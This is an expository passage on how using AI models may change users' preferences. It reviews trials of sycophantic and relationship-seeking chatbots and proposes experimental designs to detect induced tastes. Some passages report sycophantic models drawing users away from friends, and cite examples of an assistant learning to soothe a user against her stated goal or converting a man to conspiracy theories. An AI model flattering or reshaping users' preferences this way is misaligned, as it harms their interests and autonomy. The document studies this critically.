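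*Tailored to you* gives weaker evidence about exposure than about personalisation, because it randomised who got a personalised model but gave everybody five conversations. The rise over sessions could come from using the chatbot or from anything else that changed between Monday and Friday. For example, each session had its own topic, and people may find a chatbot more useful when they discuss boundaries with a difficult relative than when they list the qualities of an ideal relationship. A group that had only the first and last conversations would have helped separate these causes.

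#### Attachment

Kirk and colleagues also asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Users of the relationship-seeking models were six points sadder on average. Sadness rose by 1.92 points a week across all the groups, and more steeply with the friendlier models. The researchers interpret this as a growing desire for something that people enjoy less and less, a pattern known from addiction research.

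The rise came mainly in the last week, though, when participants were about to lose the model for good. The same question then referred to a bigger loss, so part of the increase could be a reaction to the ending. Other signs of a bond weakened. Participants' feeling that the model understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with friendlier models. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, however, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral model. Their participants always asked for personal advice, whereas half of Kirk and colleagues' participants argued about policy, and the two studies used different models.

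Averages also hide differences between people. For 45.2% of participants, liking and sadness at parting both rose over the month, while 23.0% became sadder to stop even though they liked the model less. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by the direction of each trend, so these groups include some who barely changed. If Nora is in the second group, her ratings would suggest that she is losing interest while she is becoming more reluctant to give up the model.

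### What the single conversation adds

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one session with a model, which took 30 to 40 minutes including surveys. About 87% of them answered more questions roughly a month later. Comparing the two trials should show what the other 19 conversations in the first trial add.

After a month of use, people with the relationship-seeking models scored 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale of how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. After a single conversation, the difference was 1.29 points and wasn't statistically significant. The difference in belief that AI is really conscious was also larger after a month (4.93 points) than after one conversation (0.88 points). These results suggest that a brief encounter has little effect on these attitudes.

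These results don't establish that the number of conversations caused the difference between the groups. The month-long group answered on the day of its last conversation, and the other group answered a month after its only one. Perhaps the effect of 20 conversations would also have faded in a month. The trial, as reported, didn't follow up with the month-long group later, which could have settled this.

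One measure avoids that problem. At the end of both trials, straight after people had used the model, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down. People could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the model, which took time for no extra pay. In the month-long trial, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single conversation. Making the model friendlier affected the decision only in the month-long trial.

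But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, and Kirk and colleagues say that this comparison can't establish cause. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already be more inclined to say goodbye to it. About 9% of those who started the month-long trial left before the end, and they were probably less keen than those who stayed. The researchers could have avoided these doubts by recruiting one pool of people and randomly assigning each person to one conversation or 20.

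### Choosing between AI and people

The other common question is whether people who use AI become more inclined to turn to it instead of to another person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, both before and after 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They could tick a chatbot, a human or both. Here are the answers from the three randomly assigned groups.

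| Type of conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Chose a human before | Chose a human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Support for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, but fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The open-ended result is most relevant to ordinary use, because those participants talked about whatever they liked.

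The gap in the first column is a warning sign. Before the trial could influence them, people in the personal group were already 11.4 points more likely to choose AI than people in the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large between at least one pair of groups in only about two trials in a thousand.

Dropout and exclusions could explain why the people analysed in the personal group were unusually open to AI from the start. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. Of those left out, 644 had missed too many daily tasks, 535 lacked the first or last survey, and the rest dropped out or failed one of several other conditions. People who dislike telling a chatbot their troubles have more reason to quit when the daily prompt asks about them, which would leave the personal group with people more open to AI. The main paper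 lists the exclusions by reason and not by type of conversation, so readers can't check whether this happened.

The unequal start doesn't by itself explain the rise. If it had been a fluke in how people answered the first survey, the personal group's share should have fallen afterwards. The researchers also adjusted for people's first answers and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. But the adjustment can't remove every effect of people dropping out, because those who stay may also be easily won over.

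Some of this loss was probably harmless, because only 1,911 people completed the first survey and the others may have left before they knew what they would have to discuss. But about half of those 1,911 are missing from the results, too many for the bounds described in the chapter on holdouts to be of much use. The researchers set their exclusion rules in advance, which kept them from choosing rules to suit the results but doesn't make the groups alike again. Kirk and colleagues kept about 90% of their participants to the end, after screening people before assignment and allowing them to miss one session a week.

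The trial also had no group without AI, so the 12.8-point difference between the changes in the personal and non-personal groups is an estimate of the effect of discussing personal matters with ChatGPT instead of other matters. Using ChatGPT at all might have changed everyone's answers, and something in the news that month might have too. A before-and-after comparison within a single group is weaker still. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people edited AI-written drafts to match their own style and afterwards said they were more likely to use AI for such writing. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that change came from editing the drafts and how much from spending a session thinking about AI.

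#### A five-minute conversation

The same researchers did compare AI with an alternative in their short experiments. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI system or a stranger. The researchers then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

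That looks like a large effect of using AI, but the paper's own counts suggest otherwise.

| Talked to | Number of people | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| A human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Support for AI rose by only 2.4 points among people who used it, and fell by 16.7 points among people who talked to a stranger. Most of the 24.6-point gap therefore seems to come from people discovering that strangers were less judgemental than they had feared, rather than from AI winning people over. The wording changed slightly between the two questions, so the comparison is rough. AI did win over some people, since those who had first asked for a human were more likely to choose AI later if they had talked to it. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so they can't show exactly how much each conversation contributed.

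#### Advice from friends and family

Ibrahim and colleagues included people who used no AI in the trial. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed 1,364. Each of the three AI groups used a different model to discuss dilemmas in which participants might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship. The sycophantic model supported whatever the user thought, the neutral one set out several views without taking sides, and the challenging one argued against the user's view.

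Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They remained more inclined to turn to friends and family, but the difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic model were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

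The group without AI can't serve as a comparison for the main result. Its members answered surveys only at the start and end, but the researchers asked the question about where to take problems every week. That question was also about the chatbot each person had been using, and this group had none. The main result therefore compares two kinds of AI, and can't show whether the neutral model also drew people away from their friends. The researchers also couldn't measure change from the start of the trial, because they had asked then about "an AI chatbot" in general.

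The difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups appeared early and persisted for three weeks, which fits a direct effect at least as well as a history effect. People may have preferred asking a chatbot that agreed with them, and might have said so after one conversation. The researchers would have needed to give everyone the same model at the end to find out whether three weeks of agreement had changed them.

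*Tailored to you* measured something similar. After five days, adjusting for their comfort at the start, participants were 0.62 points more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, and 1.26 points more comfortable than asking an acquaintance. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had received a summary of each person's answers to a long survey. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a chatbot with this information seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

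If Nora came to prefer a chatbot to her sister for advice, she would bring the assistant more of the personal troubles that warm replies suit. That would affect the company's ratings even if her taste in replies stayed the same.

### The missing choice between replies

Ibrahim and colleagues came close to measuring taste in a separate experiment. 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic model was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

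The researchers hadn't given these 500 people different histories before they chose between styles. The people in the three-week trial did have different histories, but they never made that choice. If the trial had ended with the 500-person experiment, it would have been a crossed design and could have measured whether history affects taste.

Kirk and colleagues also had most of what they needed for this test. Before their main trials, 297 other people chatted with four versions of the model side by side and ranked them by preference. Before the month-long trial, its participants described their ideal assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and the researchers used those answers to sort them into sceptics and enthusiasts. If the participants had done both tasks after the twentieth session, the results would have shown whether a month with a friendly model changed what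 people wanted from an assistant and which one they picked.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), a writing experiment, compared people who had different histories but were now using the same tool. Writers who had first worked with an AI model in Spanish used AI drafts less when they went on to write an advertisement in English, although the underlying model hadn't changed. Writers who started in English later used AI drafts more in Spanish. Past exposure evidently affected later use. But the experiment measured how much people used the tool, and a few poor Spanish drafts may have convinced them that AI writes badly without changing what they like in a text.

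Three searches of research preprints found no trial that assigned people's exposure to an assistant and then measured which replies they preferred. The searches didn't cover medical journals or news reports, so such a trial may exist.

Such a trial wouldn't have to be larger than those above. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group. With groups of that size and a single choice per person at the end, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a history effect of 11 points. Using six matched pairs per person would lower the detectable effect to about 6.5 points, and adding baseline judgements would lower it to about five. Collecting these judgements would add perhaps ten minutes to each participant's first and last sessions.

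## Deciding what a difference between the groups means

In the crossed design, there was a seven-point gap between people who had used the warm model and people who had used the plain one. Past use caused that gap, but the gap doesn't show how past use changed people. Nora may have come to like warmth from reading so much of it. Or she may have suspected at first that a gushing assistant was covering up weak advice, and learned over the months that its advice was sound. Both changes count as induced, because neither would have happened without the assistant. A company would probably want to train on the second, but it might hesitate to train on the first.

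### Six explanations and how to test them

A created taste is a liking that comes from exposure to a style. Five other changes can produce the same difference between the groups. Users learn what assistants can do, so they stop believing a reply that wrongly claims a task is impossible. They get better at spotting errors, such as an invented court case. They get used to a trait that charmed or annoyed them in the first week, and it stops affecting their choices. Their standard of comparison changes, so an ordinary reply seems curt beside the warm ones they remember. They also adapt their work to the tool, and someone who pastes every reply into a spreadsheet will want short lines.

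An investigator can separate these explanations with four tests. In the first, people judge some pairs of replies in which one contains a known factual error, and other pairs that differ only in style. In the second, they judge the pairs again after a month without an assistant. In the third, the investigator tells everyone about a flaw in one of the replies and checks whether the gap between the groups closes. The fourth compares people whom the company randomly assigned to different models.

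| Explanation | Factual and stylistic pairs | After a month's break | After everyone hears of a flaw | Users of different past models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created taste | Choices change on stylistic pairs only | Lasts or fades slowly | Gap remains | Each group leans towards its own model's style |
| Knowledge of what assistants can do | Choices change on factual pairs, and on stylistic ones if people had read something into the style | Lasts | Gap closes if the flaw was what experienced users knew about | Similar after equally capable models |
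| Skill at spotting errors | More correct choices on factual pairs only | Mostly lasts | Gap closes | Same direction for everyone |
| Habituation | Weaker reactions to style, whether liking or dislike | First reaction returns | Gap remains | Each group reacts less to the style it knows |
| New standard of comparison | Scores change more than choices | Fades, faster if people read something else | Gap remains | A mildly warm reply seems cold after a warm model and friendly after a plain one |
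| Adapted work habits | Choices change mostly on people's own tasks | Lasts if the routine does | Gap remains unless the flaw disrupts the routine | Depends on the job as well as the model |

These entries are predictions that follow from what each explanation means. Real results will be messier, since several changes can happen to one person at once. The investigator should write down the expected pattern for the trait being studied before seeing any results, because afterwards almost any pattern can seem to fit one of the six explanations.

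The break has to outlast the effects of the judging session. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, and then to choose between two imaginary offers. As the students decided, their ratings moved in favour of the offer they were choosing. A week later the ratings had returned to about where they began, and in a second experiment with 82 students they did so in less than 15 minutes. Judging two dozen pairs of replies might likewise lead people to prefer warmth by the end of the session. If so, that part of the preference should be gone a week later. Both experiments looked at single decisions, so they don't show how long the effects of six months' use would last.

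In the flaw test, people may switch their choice because they think the investigator wants them to. To measure this, the investigator can tell a random half of each group about a trivial flaw instead, such as a missing comma, and subtract the share who switch in that half from the share who switch in the other.

### When experienced users prefer shorter replies

To apply the tests to length, suppose a company randomly assigns people to a concise model, a wordy model or no assistant for six months. Everyone then chooses between short and long replies. In half the pairs, the long reply only repeats itself. In the other half, it adds a warning the user needs, such as that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. The table gives invented numbers for the share choosing the short reply under two possible outcomes.

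| Group | Long reply repeats itself | Long reply adds a needed warning |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 45% | 30% |
| *If people learned to judge length* | | |
| Concise model | 60% | 20% |
| Wordy model | 60% | 20% |
| *If the models created tastes* | | |
| Concise model | 60% | 42% |
| Wordy model | 36% | 22% |

If people have learned to judge length, they choose the short reply more often when the extra text is padding and less often when it matters, whichever model they used. If the models created their preferences, people tend to choose the length they are used to, even when that means missing the warning. A company that tested only users of the concise model, and only on replies with padding, would see 60% in both cases.

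The investigator could get further evidence by pointing out the repetition that pads the long reply. If the share choosing the short reply then rises from 45% to 58% in the group without an assistant, most of the 15-point gap came from something people can learn from a single sentence. If the share hardly moves, the experienced users probably differ in taste or habits. One likely habit is asking follow-up questions. Nora may prefer a short first reply because she can always ask for more. To test this, the investigator could tell a random half of each group that they can't ask a second question. If Nora's preference depends on that habit, she should choose the long reply more often when told this.

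The results could also fall between the two outcomes. Suppose that, on the pairs with padding, the short reply is chosen by 66% of people who used the concise model, 54% of those who used the wordy one and 45% of those without an assistant. The average for the two models is 60%. If their separate effects are equal and opposite, 15 points of the change are common to both models and six are specific to each. Learning would explain a common change, but so would a taste that both models created. The pairs with the warning help to tell these apart, because people who had learned to judge length would choose the short reply less often there.

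### Acquired tastes in beer reviews

A study of consumer reviews shows how hard it is to separate learning from created taste without an experiment. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, collected 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films from about 1.1 million people. They built a recommender system with five levels of experience, each with its own rule for predicting ratings. The system assigned each review to the level that predicted it best, without letting anyone move down a level. Some people started at the highest level, and others stayed at the lowest throughout.

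This system predicted people's most recent ratings with 14% less error than a standard recommender, and 10% less than one in which the whole community's taste changed together. People at the same level of experience gave similar ratings even when they wrote years apart, which is evidence that people's tastes change with their own experience and not only with fashion.

On the site RateBeer, experts' and beginners' ratings differed by up to half a star out of five. Beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, and experts rated almost all strong ales higher than beginners did. Experts also agreed with one another about the same product more closely than beginners did.

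The experts may have agreed with one another because they had learned to recognise good beer or because they had adopted the tastes prevailing on the site. The top-rated beers were mostly bitter ales, and experts were more enthusiastic than beginners about highly rated beers and harsher about poorly rated ones. McAuley and Leskovec call "expertise" an interpretation of their model and don't claim that experts are better judges. Their study was also observational. People who later left the sites had started at about the same level as those who stayed but had gained experience more slowly, so survivorship could account for some of the difference between beginners and experts.

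The study has no equivalent of the table's group with a different past model. That group would be people who learned about beer on a site whose users prized lagers. If they also came to prefer strong ales, learning would be the better explanation. If they came to prefer lagers, each site would have been creating its users' taste.

The study found hardly any products that beginners disliked and experts liked, or the reverse. Experience mostly strengthened opinions that beginners already held. An investigator comparing users of an assistant should therefore also check whether experienced users reverse the newcomers' choices or make the same choices more often. A reversal on matched pairs would be harder to explain as practice in applying a taste that newcomers already had.

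### Why newcomers are not a clean standard

If a company finds that its assistant created a preference, training only on newcomers' ratings won't reliably capture what people wanted before they used the assistant, because newcomers' first choices also depend on novelty. The friendly models' shrinking lead in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests this effect.

Newcomers also haven't yet worked out what they want. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people build their preferences as they go when a product is new to them, and that these become more stable with experience. To study people with no experience, they used unpleasant noises, which people don't shop for. They paid 84 students to take part, and each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the payment. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some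 also heard them, and others chose between two noises and heard the one they picked. Some of those choosing had one option that was plainly better, while the rest had to make trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more points. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who had to make trade-offs.

Someone who has used only one assistant is like the students who heard the noises without choosing. She knows what warm replies are like but may never have had to give up anything to get them. Stable preferences also aren't necessarily wise. The students became more consistent about the noises even though there was no right answer, so consistency alone can't show that experienced users have learned something true.

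Newcomers' ratings also depend on how the company introduces its product. Before new MovieLens users rate any films, they divide points among groups of films, and the site uses those points to decide which titles to show them first. Fan and colleagues found that 49% of the users in their study finished all their ratings in one day. From those users, the site has only first impressions of films it helped select. An assistant that asks people to pick a tone when they sign up would influence their first ratings similarly.

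Many new users have already used other assistants, and all of them live among people who write with AI, so their choices don't show what they would prefer without any exposure to AI.

A company can estimate how much inexperience contributes to the gap between newcomers and long-term users by giving a random half of its newcomers some practice before the probe set. The practice might consist of 20 choices that involve trade-offs, with equal amounts of warm and plain text. If the gap is seven points without practice and three with it, about four points reflect inexperience that a short session can remove. Practice is also a form of exposure, so the company should report both gaps.

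### From the average to the individual

If past use raises the number of people choosing the warm reply from 55 to 65 in 100, anywhere from 10 to 45 of those 65 votes could be induced. The earlier example assumed 15, but the company can't work out the actual number from the two totals alone.

The lower limit applies if nobody moved from the warm reply to the plain one. The upper limit applies if all 45 people who would have chosen the plain reply moved to the warm one, while 35 others moved from warm to plain. So if we know only that Nora used the assistant and chose the warm reply, the chance that her vote is induced is between 10 in 65 (15%) and 45 in 65 (69%).

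First-day judgements can narrow this range. Suppose half of each group leaned towards warmth on the first day and half leaned towards plain replies.

| First-day leaning | Would choose warm under the reference history | Chose warm after six months | Possible induced votes for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (50 people) | 46 | 48 | 2 to 4 |
| Plain (50 people) | 9 | 17 | 8 to 17 |
| Everyone | 55 | 65 | 10 to 21 |

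The upper limit falls from 45 votes to 21. The company also learns that a vote for warmth is much more likely to be induced if it comes from someone who first leaned towards plain replies. It still can't tell which individual votes were induced, because some people's choices would have changed anyway.

This matters if the company wants to remove the history effect from its training data. If the true number of induced votes is 15, deleting every vote for warmth from long-term users would remove those 15 along with 50 that people would have cast anyway. Reweighting the votes so that 55% favour warmth would correct the total without treating any particular user's preference as wrong. Reweighting wouldn't help with an assistant that learns each user's preferences separately, because correcting those would require knowing whether Nora's own preference was induced.

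### When the groups don't differ

If both groups choose the warm reply equally often, the assistant may have had no effect on taste. Three other explanations need checking first.

The groups' exposure may have been too similar to produce a difference. People assigned to the warm model might have used it only twice a week, or might have found it barely warmer than the plain one. The company can check the usage records and the warmth scores of the replies, and ask people how warm their assistant seemed. If they noticed no difference, the trial hasn't tested whether warmth changes taste. A holdout can also miss a change that AI has caused across society, because both groups will have changed.

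The trial may also have been too small. With 500 people in each group and one choice per person, a one-point gap has a margin of error of about six points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from five points away from warmth to seven points towards it. Because that range includes the seven-point effect in the crossed design, "no significant difference" would be a poor summary of the result.

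A better method is to decide beforehand how small an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole range lies within that limit. If the limit is two points, and the observed gap is exactly zero, the company would need about 4,750 people in each group, since

1.96² × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,750

A real trial should be larger still, because chance will usually move the observed gap away from zero.

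Opposite changes may also have cancelled out. For example, half of the users might at first choose the warm reply 80% of the time and the other half 30%. Six months later, the first half might choose it 90% of the time and the second half 20%. The average is 55% both times, although everybody has changed. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would favor warmth by the same small margin as before, but it would suit each half less well.

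To detect this, the investigator can compare how widely individual shares vary within each group. In the example, their standard deviation rises from 25 points to 35. Each person has to judge many pairs, because with only a few, most of the spread would come from chance. The investigator should also choose in advance a few kinds of people to examine separately, such as those who leaned towards plain replies on the first day. Someone who searches through dozens of subgroups afterwards will probably find opposite changes in some of them by chance.

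### Whether native preferences should count for more

Suppose the tests all suggest that the assistant created Nora's liking for warmth. It appears only on stylistic pairs, survives a break and matches the model she used. The company would still have to decide whether to try to satisfy it, ignore it or undo it, and calling one taste "native" doesn't settle that question.

#### Preferences that people construct when asked

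The contrast between a real preference and one that the assistant put there assumes that Nora had a settled preference to begin with. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a collection of research that they edited, describe evidence that people often build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. In an earlier article of the same title, Slovic recounts an experiment that the two ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered these bets:

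| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize, and people chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People focused on the chance of winning when they chose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

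The way an investigator asks can change the answer even when no gambling is involved. Slovic describes two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An investigator who finds a history effect in people's choices should therefore check whether it also appears when people edit a reply to suit themselves or say how long they would wait for a warmer one.

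Researchers disagree about how widely this view applies. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging a feature on its own, which makes them rely on comparisons. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that people can construct stable preferences, and that Simonson's idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear. According to *Values and preferences*, part of the dispute is about the word "constructed". If it means only that context affects a preference, people construct all their preferences.

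A history effect is still meaningful, because the company can ask people with different histories the same question and compare their answers. But the way people construct preferences weakens the claim that newcomers' answers have special authority. If Nora constructed her June preference from the cues around her, she did the same in January, so that can't be what is wrong with the June preference.

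The company also can't claim that it merely finds out what people want. Slovic quotes an argument that people who survey the public's values work as "architects" more than as "archaeologists". He also describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options helps to form the preference the patient then expresses. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that doctors should do this consciously, without dominating the patient. An assistant's developer has less contact with any one person than a doctor does, but it supplies cues to millions of people every day.

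Experience can also correct mistakes. After many failed attempts, economists eliminated the reversals between choices and prices in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. Users of an assistant get plenty of repetition but often little feedback on the results. If a warm reply gives Nora slightly worse advice about her rent, she may never find out.

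#### Preferences that shrink to fit what is available

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different objection, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because it can't have them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. He asked why a society should treat people's wants as the test of a fair arrangement if the arrangement had shaped those wants.

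An assistant could also create a preference by leaving something out. A user whose assistant hedges every answer may stop wanting clear recommendations and rate the hedged replies highly. The company could cite such ratings as proof that nobody misses clear advice. An experiment can test this by offering a random half of these users direct answers for several weeks. If that half begins to prefer direct answers and the other half doesn't, the earlier ratings are a weak justification for withholding direct answers.

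Elster's objection doesn't apply to every induced preference. If Nora can ask for plain replies whenever she likes, she hasn't given up on something out of reach. People also shape their own desires on purpose, as when someone trains herself to enjoy exercise. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that shaping desires this way leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes do not. By that standard, a company would want to know whether Nora's liking for warmth fits with her other preferences. It may not if she says she wants blunt criticism of her work but picks soothing replies whenever she gets the chance.

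Another possible test is whether the influence worked without the user's knowledge, though that alone can't discredit a preference. A user who turned up the assistant's warmth herself is in a different position from one whose assistant grew warmer through unannounced updates. But most people came to like certain foods or music without noticing, and few would want a company to disregard those preferences.

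#### Later endorsement

Perhaps the person herself should decide. The company could show Nora her choices from January and June, explain what the experiment found, give her samples of both styles and ask whether she is happy with the change. If she understands how her taste changed and still approves, it is hard to see why anyone should overrule her.

But her approval may be induced as well. Bob, the man who became a conspiracy theorist, would approve of his own conversion. In a less extreme example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but the assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

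The crossed design can show how much people's approval of a change in taste depends on which model they used. The company describes the same change to people who used the warm model and people who used the plain one, and asks both groups whether they would welcome it. If 80% of the first group and 76% of the second say yes, using the warm model had little to do with the approval. If the figures are 80% and 35%, most of the approval depends on having already changed. Even then, the second group may be wrong, just as beginners might refuse to be made fond of bitter ale because they can't yet imagine enjoying it. Letting the second group try the warm model first would give them a better idea of the change, but it would also expose them to some of the influence the company was trying to avoid.

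Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person, including those she might become, would rate the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. But the more those versions disagree, the less the rule allows, and often it would permit only leaving the person alone.

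#### What discarding acquired tastes would cost

If the company ignored every induced preference, it would avoid the problem of induced approval but lose whatever its users had learned, such as how to tell padding from a needed warning in the example about length. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

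People can still change even if the company holds on to their early preferences. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. The company could instead follow the preferences people would have developed without the assistant, which is close to what a holdout measures. But it would then give up any improvement the assistant could have brought about.

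Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each rule either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be useful. They also point out that people's judgement of an example can reverse when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Bob's scores of −100 at first and +100 afterwards could also describe a student who dreads her first mathematics lesson and then comes to love the subject. Many people would want the system to give the student her lesson but not to influence Bob.

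An experiment can therefore inform the decision but can't settle it. Researchers can use one to estimate how far a taste moved and to test whether the change fades, whether telling people a relevant fact reverses it, and whether people with a different history would welcome it. If a company learned that Nora's taste disappears once she hears about a flaw, it would have good reason to discount that taste, provided it also holds the widely shared value judgement that informed choices deserve more weight than uninformed ones.

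Other judgements, such as whose votes to train on, are more contested and can change the next model. If the company trains on the votes of its present users, 65% of which favour warmth, the warm reply gets a lead of 0.62. If it trains on the votes of a holdout group, 55% of which favour warmth, the lead is 0.20. Giving the two groups equal weight gives a lead of 0.41. All three figures describe the same people accurately, so a larger trial would make each more precise, but the company would still have to choose between them.
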